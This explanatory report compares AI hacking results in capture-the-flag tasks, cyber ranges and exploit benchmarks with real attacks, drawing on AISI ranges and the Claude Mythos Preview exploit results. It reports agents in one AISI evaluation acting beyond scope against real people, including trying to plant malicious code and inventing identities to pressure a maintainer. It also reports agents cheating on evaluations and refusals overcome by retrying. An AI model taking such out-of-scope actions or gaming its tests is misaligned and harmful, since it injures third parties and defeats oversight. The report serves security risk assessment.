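# AI hacking in tests and in real attacks: how far results carry over

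## Demonstrations, operations and the gap between them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers have tested for several years whether such agents can break into computers, first with puzzles, then with known flaws in real programs, and more recently with simulated company networks. Meanwhile, criminals and state hackers have begun using the same kinds of models against real victims.

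A *demonstration* is a result that an AI system achieves under conditions the tester set, such as a benchmark, a simulated network or an authorised test. An *operation* is an unauthorised attack on a real target by someone who wants something from it. Real targets have defenders, unfamiliar systems and consequences for mistakes. Most tests have few of these, so it is unclear how well a demonstration predicts an operation. Defenders who read too much or too little into a test score will misjudge what to fix first and how fast. Developers and governments rely on the same scores to decide who may use a new model, how soon, and with which safeguards.

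### An attack from start to finish

Brindle & Sons is a fictional bathroom tile wholesaler with forty employees, an online shop, one file server, and a contractor who looks after the computers two days a week. The *attack chain* is the sequence of steps in an attack, from finding a target, to entering and moving through its network, to theft, damage or payment.

An attacker scans the internet for companies that run a certain remote-access program, because the program has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The scan happens to find Brindle, whose turnover looks large enough to make it worth attacking. To get in, the attacker still needs an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw, and writing one can be much harder than knowing that the flaw exists.

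The program's maker released a patch (a corrected version) three weeks ago, but Brindle's contractor has not installed it. The flaw is therefore an *n-day*, one that is already public or patched. A *zero-day* is a flaw the vendor does not yet know of, so there is no patch to install. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). With n-days, defenders have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers now start scanning for a newly announced flaw within minutes, often before security teams have finished reading the announcement, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

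An attacker who has a password may not need a flaw. A *phishing* message, which tricks an employee into giving the password away, would also have let an attacker into Brindle's network. According to CSIS, 82 per cent of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware (malicious software).

The attacker now controls one machine with the rights of an ordinary employee, but the valuable files are elsewhere. The attacker must next learn the layout of the network, gain wider rights (*privilege escalation*) and reach the file server (*lateral movement*). This is slow, exploratory work, and any step may set off an alarm. Whether the alarm matters depends on whether there is an *active defender*, a person or system that notices an intrusion and acts to stop it while it is under way. Brindle has one only on the two days a week when the contractor works.

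At the server the attacker copies the customer records, locks the originals with *ransomware* and demands money. Somebody then has to negotiate, collect the payment in cryptocurrency and launder it into money that the police can't trace back. Laundering is a separate trade. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, and sorted them into six stages from technical preparation to laundering. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6 per cent posted in only one stage, and posts about laundering drew more replies on average than posts about any other stage. The study covered fraud, not ransomware, but both kinds of criminal need to turn their proceeds into usable money.

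### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own produces text. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how coding tools let it act. Developers train the model to write requests in a fixed format, for example to read or write a file. Software around the model finds these requests in the text and carries them out, and the process repeats.

The surrounding software is the *scaffold*: it supplies tools, memory and instructions. For exploit writing it may have to run the target program, apply the model's draft exploit and check whether it worked, to take the example in Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*. Somebody has to build all this. A test score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and a criminal who rents the same model does not get the tester's scaffold with it. (The criminal may also have a better one.)

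### The ladder of evidence

Question-and-answer tests provide the weakest evidence. They are useful for tracking a model during development, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that they may not reflect what a competent attacker can do. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found a substantial gap between models' security knowledge and their ability to apply it.

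The most basic hands-on test is a *capture-the-flag task* (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle in which the agent connects to a vulnerable server and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the British government's AI Security Institute, Ghanem (2025) described several drawbacks. The result is pass or fail, so a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. Players post their solutions online. Most tasks run on Linux, on a handful of machines that can all see each other, with hardly any false leads and nobody watching. The posted solutions are a serious problem for interpreting scores. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) cites work by Milner and colleagues, who checked agents' logs to separate real exploitation from runs in which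 the agent had found an exposed answer or looked up the solution.

An *exploit benchmark* replaces the puzzle with real software, which is larger and untidier than puzzle code. In CyberGym, a widely used one, the agent gets a program's source code and a description of a known vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. But crashing the program can be enough, and the agent is told which flaw to look for. In Brindle's case, this task covers only part of one step.

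A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole attack chain, using what it finds in one step to carry out later ones. For example, a password from one machine might open another, and a document might describe the layout of the rest of the network. Ghanem lists several operating systems, firewalls between machines, red herrings, realistic monitoring, and a goal such as extracting data or disrupting industrial equipment among the things a good range needs. AISI has since run frontier models on ranges of this type. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that ranges can show when individual skills begin to add up to a realistic break-in, which tests of isolated skills cannot.

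Ranges still omit some steps of a real attack. When Ghanem spoke, AISI's ranges gave the agent its first foothold rather than making it gain one. *AgentCyberRange* leaves out phishing, attacks on cloud accounts, and attacks through a supplier's software. Good ranges are also scarce, partly, Ghanem guesses, because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

An *authorised test on a live network* uses systems that nobody designed for testing. The network has forgotten servers, odd configurations, employees at work, and perhaps a security team that has not been warned. The test is still artificial because the testers have permission. The owner decides which machines they may attack, and they stop short of causing damage. They also don't risk prison if a mistake exposes them, and they have no criminal proceeds to launder.

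Only a *real operation* has all the conditions of an attack, including the need to profit and to avoid being caught. Real operations are also the least well measured. A benchmark counts every attempt and every success, but operations come to light when somebody detects them, and most failures go unreported. The accounts usually come from security vendors and AI companies, which seldom publish the underlying data, and Hughes and colleagues point out that there are clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

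Each step up the ladder is more realistic but allows less control and measurement. Higher steps are not necessarily harder. A hard CTF task can demand far more skill than exploiting Brindle's unpatched remote-access program. Success in an operation shows that the system was good enough for that victim, so an agent that breaks into a hundred targets like Brindle may be a worse hacker than one that failed on a well-built cyber range.

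### Two gaps

The *transfer gap* is the loss in performance when a system that succeeds in a test is used against real targets. For example, many tests let the agent read the source code of the program it is attacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results from such tests do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot see the code. Brindle's attacker could read the remote-access program's code if it is open source, but not the online shop's.

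Tests can also understate risk. An agent that gets stuck on one trivial obstacle scores zero on the task, whereas a real attacker would clear the obstacle by hand and let the agent continue. The *International AI Safety Report* lists this problem and also notes that tests can overstate risk if the model saw the test data in training.

The *adoption gap* is the delay between a capability existing and attackers using it. Sundriyal and colleagues searched their Dread corpus for mentions of generative AI. People in hacking discussions began mentioning it immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first mention in the community devoted to attacking banks came 18 months after the release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months. These lags are a rough indication of adoption at best, because the two communities had only three and five mentions in data that end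 in January 2026, and talking about a tool is not the same as using it. Still, the pattern is consistent with a technology reaching different parts of a criminal trade years apart.

Hughes and colleagues offer an explanation for such delays. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, which are cheap, familiar and already built into the business. Dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out holds many of these businesses back. They draw a comparison with Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a memory chip's contents by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Criminals largely ignore Rowhammer, although it works in the laboratory.

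Better tests of models can measure the transfer gap but cannot measure the adoption gap, which depends on prices, habits, access to models and what attackers already have. The adoption gap can close without any advance in AI, for instance when someone packages a working scaffold and sells it.

This is why an absence of attacks does not show an absence of capability. Attackers may not have started using what exists, or may have no reason to while old methods still work. They may also be using it unnoticed, because an exploit written by a model looks to Brindle much like one written by a person. The absence is still some evidence about adoption if somebody was looking in the right place. On the forums they studied, Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI agents that run criminal logistics, and they reasonably say they would have expected guides and resellers by then if use were common.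 That is useful evidence about low-level forums but not about intelligence services. Such evidence also goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* stated in February 2026 that no one had reported an end-to-end AI attack in the real world. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first attack pipeline running without a person.

### Degrees of autonomy

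"Autonomous" covers at least three arrangements. At the lowest level of autonomy, *AI assists a person*. Brindle's attacker asks a model to explain an error message or draft a phishing email, and does the rest by hand. The relevant measure is *uplift*, how much more the person achieves with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. At the middle level, *AI runs stages between human decisions*. An agent maps Brindle's network unaided and reports back, and a person decides whether to attack the server. At the highest level, *AI runs the chain*, from target to outcome, without human intervention. The first two arrangements have a *human in the loop*, a person who must choose, approve, correct or complete steps for the attack to proceed.

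Published scales divide this differently, and some count tasks. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has a six-level table that marks whether a system plans, scans, exploits and mitigates. Its top two levels have identical ticks in all four columns, yet the table lists an existing product at one and calls the other "aspirational", so the list of tasks cannot be what separates them. Who makes the decisions seems a better criterion. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses it, describing an autonomous cyber weapon as one that picks its own targets and actions without real-time human approval of each engagement. The weapon still chooses from a set of targets, and acts within an authorisation, laid down by a state.

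AI hacking systems can run without human approval and still perform poorly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) rated 39 of 47 offensive research systems as highly autonomous, and most of the 47 needed no human approval. Their main failures were bad plans and lost context. Leaving an agent unsupervised is easy in a laboratory, where a failed attempt does no harm.

When a headline calls an attack autonomous, a person may still have done any of these jobs:

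- Building the system. Someone wrote the scaffold, chose the models, paid for them and perhaps worked around their safeguards.
- Choosing targets, either by name or by setting the rule that put Brindle on the list.
- Approving steps, especially those that are hard to undo, such as locking the files.
- Repairing failures. An operator who restarts a stuck agent twice a night may not think of this as taking part, but the attack would have stopped without it.
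- Using what was stolen. Customer records are worth nothing until someone sells them, exploits them or extorts money with them, and an intrusion can run unattended from end to end and still leave all of that to people.

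## Attacks on a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber ranges provide the clearest record of how quickly agents have improved at whole attack chains. A model released in February 2026 got about halfway through AISI's simulated attack on a small company. In December, AISI reported that two newer models had broken into a much better secured network in every run they completed. Neither network had anyone defending it, but a smaller group of experiments did include defenders.

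### The two original ranges

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates a small corporate network of about 20 hosts (computers and servers) on four subnets, or separate sections of the network. AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives these figures. The agent starts with access to the network and must reach a protected internal database and steal its data. In Brindle's case, this would be getting from the employee's machine to the file server, although there is much less network to cross there.

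According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to combine network scanning, exploitation, password theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It runs in a plain scaffold with the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers. A run can last for up to 100 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The scaffold condenses earlier work during the run so that the model can keep track of it.

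AISI publishes scores for how many runs finish the whole attack and how many steps the average run completes. The count of finished runs does not include runs that nearly finish. The step average counts a network scan the same as a difficult piece of reverse engineering, so an agent that goes from 8 steps to 16 has not necessarily done twice the work.

At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, a figure it used in both April and July 2026. The time is sometimes given as 14 hours, and it is unclear why. Either way, an attempt by a model costs far less than the expert's time.

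Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs physical machinery. Cooling Tower has fewer steps than the first range, but models took longer to solve it.

### Results from February to December 2026

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete solutions of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model better known for finding flaws in real software, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16. Since the three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

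Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower at this point. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, completing The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Today. The Decoder put its average at around 22 steps, level with Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It also reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI pointed out that capability can jump without a new model release.

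With only ten attempts per model, the ranking of these models is uncertain, although they can clearly complete the attack. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 7 to 65 per cent for a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and 26 to 88 per cent for one that succeeds in 6. A low success rate matters less in a range than on a real network. Each run in a range starts afresh, so an agent with a 30 per cent chance of success needs a little over three tries on average. On a real company's network, the first failure might set off an alarm, and defenders would then be looking for a second attempt.

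In July AISI ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, with 43 runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers what some of the agents did outside the range, so it gives no solve rates. The task, according to OpenAI, was to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, and the prompt named the networks in scope. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

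This happened partly because a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. This evidence about real attacks is limited and arose by accident, but unlike range results, it involves targets that did not know there was a test. The most serious attempts all failed, though AISI judged that several came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on human vigilance.

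OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was a larger step up. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tasks. On one of them, CyScenarioBench, average success rose from 27 to 59 per cent. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, success on the hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 per cent, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

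AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the most difficult range AISI had built. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes, for an estimated $50 of computing. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's results and those of the Astra models.

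The result has important qualifications, because a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, no security team was watching, and AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Still, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress had caught AISI, which built the test, off guard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which AISI had consulted on its harder ranges, responded the same month. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argued that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

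### Time horizons and how fast they double

Two ranges were too few to fit a trend, so AISI also tracks progress with a measure that does not use them, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. AISI tests models on a suite of self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a web application. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. From the models' success rates, it estimates the time horizon for an 80 per cent chance of success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this was 16 minutes.

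The minutes refer to the expert's working time, which can be very different from the model's. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes 22 seconds, while AISI thought it could take a human expert about 12 hours.

AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the best models at each date. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is H × 2^(*t*/*d*). AISI estimated *d* at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, the second time using models since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so 16 minutes would become 45 or 94 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above both curves. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

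The pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The estimates are much less reliable for long tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. To locate a model's horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. The suite has almost none for these two models, so AISI can tell that their horizons are long but not how long.

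METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering, and AISI used its results to calculate a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. METR has since also had trouble measuring performance on the longest tasks. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50 per cent success as about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

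AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It is hard to decide what should count as cheating in a hacking test, because finding a way in that the designer overlooked is roughly what real hackers do. Looking up a published solution, however, doesn't show whether an agent could break into an unfamiliar company's network.

The time horizon is good evidence that AI hacking ability grew very fast up to the spring of 2026. It is a poor guide to when agents will be able to hack well-defended companies, because none of the tasks has a defender and the strongest models are now too capable for the tasks to measure.

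### Which way the limits push the results

AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack an active defender, which is the largest omission, and the defensive software that many companies run. This makes them easier to attack than a well-run network. The gap is probably larger for long attacks, which give a security team more time to react. The simulation is closer to reality for a company like Brindle, where nobody is watching on five days out of seven.

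Alerts carry no penalty either, so an agent that floods a login page with guesses scores the same as one that tries to avoid detection. This also inflates the results, and it leaves open how well agents could hide if they had to.

A third limit is the small number of machines, which leaves little to distract an agent. By contrast, the eight ranges in *AgentCyberRange* have 156 internal hosts, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the attack. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed an average of 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3 per cent with more concrete hints. Agents spent many steps on hosts that had no exploitable weakness. In one task they broke into a company wiki but missed the credentials that led to the next machine because they did not search the wiki systematically.

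These percentages are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones, because *AgentCyberRange* counts individual tasks. It also stopped each attempt after 500 steps or two hours, so some attempts may have failed because they ran out of steps or time. The researchers' account of the failed runs gives better evidence than the scores do that clutter slows agents down.

The Last Ones also has a path that is known to work, because experts arranged its flaws so that each leads to the next, whereas a real network may have no way through. The results therefore overstate how well models would do against well-maintained networks, but could understate how well they would do against neglected ones, which may have a dozen accidental ways in while a range has one. Zero Energy largely avoids this problem, because AISI planted no route and the Astra models found their own, though the setup error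 makes that evidence less clear.

The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so its scores don't measure how often an agent would manage to break in.

Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress up to the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that they would have gone further with more tokens. An attacker determined to breach a particular company could pay for a longer run. The time-horizon tests have a tighter cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI chose to keep results comparable over the years. AISI accepts that this cap understates what recent models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI has also shown that raising such caps changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so part of any measured trend depends on the token limit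 the evaluator chooses. The scaffold is also deliberately simple, while a determined attacker could work for months on improving one.

Whether the scores are too low or too high depends on the target. For a small company with unpatched machines and no security staff, the test's limits on tokens and scaffolding may well matter more than its lack of defenders, so the scores could be too low. For a bank with a security team on duty all night, they are probably much too high. This fits AISI's conclusion in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that it was uncertain whether it could attack well-defended ones.

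### How soon others get the same ability

AISI tests with safeguards off to measure the most a model can do, so a customer using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra should not expect the same results. Safeguards are a much weaker obstacle with an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

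In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 from June, the most capable open-weight model it had tested, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. That put it four to seven months behind the closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on short tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI has only a few ranges and treats the range comparison as weaker than the one on short tasks, but the results suggest that open models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

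AISI estimated that a full run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but repeated attempts help little if the model always stalls at the same place.

If the lag held, an open-weight model about as capable as the first Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading closed American models.

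### Ranges with defenders

Running the same attack with and without defenders is a direct way to learn how much their absence matters. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with AI agents on both sides. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, received an entry point but no map or passwords for the network, and a person occasionally typed "continue" when it paused. The defender, another agent, read logs and watched traffic. It could block connections, stop programs, change passwords or isolate machines, and it had the map and the administrators' passwords from the start.

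The researchers first used MHBench, an open-source range platform, with sessions of 60 minutes. They counted how many flags the attacker captured on a network of 6 hosts and on one of 30, and varied where the defender sat. These are the results with Opus 4.6 as the defender:

| Defender | Flags captured, 6 hosts | Flags captured, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, on a web server | 4 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
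| One, on a database server | not tested | 20 of 30 |
| One, on an employee's machine | not tested | 21 of 30 |
| One on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One with control of every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

(The paper's introduction puts the undefended attacker at 100 per cent on both networks, but its detailed results give 20 of 30 for the larger one.)

Guarding a single machine achieved little, because the attacker used the same flaw on the server next to it. The attacker did slightly better against one defender than against none, which shows how much results vary from run to run. Covering every host stopped the attack. On the larger network, a single defender with control of all 30 hosts stopped the attack for $1.31 in model fees.

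The zeros are less impressive given how the defenders achieved them. They finished securing the machines within 15 minutes, whereas the undefended networks lost their first flags after 22 and 29 minutes. So the experiment mostly tested whether an agent can secure a network before an attacker breaks in, and did little to test whether it can catch one already inside. On the larger network, the defenders used firewall rules that made every server unreachable, which would also have kept customers out of Brindle's online shop. The researchers scored captured flags, so they didn't penalize the defender for cutting off the business.

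Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used more realistic exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government clients, and gave the defender 30 minutes to prepare. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 hosts unopposed and none against a defender. In a scenario modelled on a technology company's network, the defender cut the number of compromised hosts by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. They also tried alias2-mini as the defender in this scenario. It is a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the authors work. It noticed the attacker in a tenth of the time Opus 4.6 had taken, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

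The technology-company scenario is the closest of these tests to an ordinary business. Its defender had a full map of the network, administrator rights and a half-hour head start, and limited the damage but did not prevent it. Few real companies have a defender with those advantages. The attacker was a model that completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average, and the Astra models are far stronger.

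Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges of this type will stay difficult as AI improves, because attacker and defender use the same models. That is a good reason to use these ranges for testing, but it is less reassuring about real networks, where attackers can adopt a new model in a week and a company like Brindle may never install a defending agent.

Some of the ranges in *AgentCyberRange* also have defences: antivirus software, *honeypots* (decoy services set up only to reveal intruders) and a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. When antivirus software deleted the code an agent used to control a machine, the agent could alter the code and quickly regain control. Agents were much worse at staying hidden. They set off honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs that could have exposed the attack to anyone reading them.

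AISI announced in May that it was adding active defences to its own ranges. Zero Energy has the stronger security controls, but still nobody reads its logs, so its results do not show whether the Astra models are as noisy as the agents in *AgentCyberRange*, or how a security team would have interpreted five hours of their activity.

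## Claude Mythos Preview and flaws in real software

AISI's ranges simulate fictional companies. In another kind of test, a model gets the code of a program that people use, such as a web browser or an operating system, and has to find a flaw or write an exploit. The flaws are real, and an exploit might work against anyone running the same version, but the model attacks a copy on the tester's machine, so there is no victim. The best-known results from such tests come from Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones.

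### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to.

The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its ideas. Many copies of the model ran in parallel, each focusing on a different file. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

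One of the flaws, in an operating system known for its security called OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a server running a certain file-sharing service. Anthropic engineers without security training also asked the model to write exploits overnight and had a working one by morning.

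Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of the flaws they found, because over 99 per cent were still unpatched. For some of the rest, they published *hashes*, digital fingerprints of the documents describing the flaws. Once those documents are released, anyone can use the hashes to check that Anthropic had them in April, but not whether they are correct.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including organisations in power, water and healthcare.

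The April claims cover both *discovery*, finding a flaw that nobody has noticed, and *exploit development*, turning a flaw into a working attack. Brindle's attacker needed only exploit development. There is much better evidence that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploit development than in discovery.

### Writing exploits

Carlini and colleagues compared how well Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages. When the researchers asked it to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment, though these successes did not necessarily involve 181 different flaws.

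The article says all its exploits work on a fully protected system, but a footnote says the Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines a compromised web page, and other protections. A real attacker would have to get past those too. The comparison between the two models is still informative because both were tested without these protections.

Two academic benchmarks followed in May. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 past flaws from ordinary programs, V8 (the engine that runs web code in Chrome) and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to make the program run code it should not be able to run. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

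Standard protections were off in these runs. One of them changes where a program keeps its code and data in memory each time it starts, so that an attacker doesn't know where they are. Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with protections on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

Mythos Preview's 45 successes amount to 5 per cent of the whole benchmark. This understates its ability somewhat, because many of the flaws cannot be exploited by anyone and because two hours was too short. In a separate six-hour experiment, with protections off, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

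*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used only 41 flaws, all in V8, but left V8's protections on. The agent gets the patch, which shows the faulty lines of code. It is scored on 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, rather than on a single pass or fail. Mythos Preview demonstrated the highest capability on 18 of the 41 flaws in at least one of three tries. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 did once when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex software. An average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5.

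The conditions of these tests differ in ways that matter for a real attack:

| Test | What the model knew about the flaw | Protections | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Opus 4.6 had already found it | No browser sandbox | 181 working exploits |
| ExploitGym | Description and triggering input | Off | 157 of 898 flaws |
| ExploitGym, successes repeated | Description and triggering input | On | 45 of 157 flaws |
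| ExploitBench | Description and patch | On within V8 | 18 of 41 flaws |
| Linux kernel, attacked remotely | Nothing | On | No working exploit |

The last row comes from Carlini and colleagues. Mythos Preview found a number of Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did combine two to four flaws into exploits that give an ordinary user full control, but an attacker first needs an account on the machine. The FreeBSD exploit worked remotely partly because the usual protections did not cover the affected code.

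Even an ExploitBench success is only part of a break-in. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares it to taking control of one browser tab. The attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox to reach the rest of the computer. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks. They did not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure of the target's software version, or whether it gets past security software.

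Telling the model where the flaw is, on the other hand, is quite realistic for n-days, since a published patch gives an attacker the same information. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch a roadmap to the bug. They tested Mythos Preview on flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it could not have remembered the answers. It produced its first exploit for a flaw in the Windows kernel within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Brindle's contractor had left a patch uninstalled for three weeks. (Attackers' own use of patches comes up later, with the exploits that AI wrote and launched without a person.)

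Anthropic was involved in both academic benchmarks. It ran the Mythos Preview trials and passed on the results, and *ExploitGym* has several authors who work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues say that every model had identical prompts. The extra file seems unlikely to explain a difference of 157 to 15 between two Anthropic models, but it could matter for the much smaller difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

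### Seven months ahead of trend

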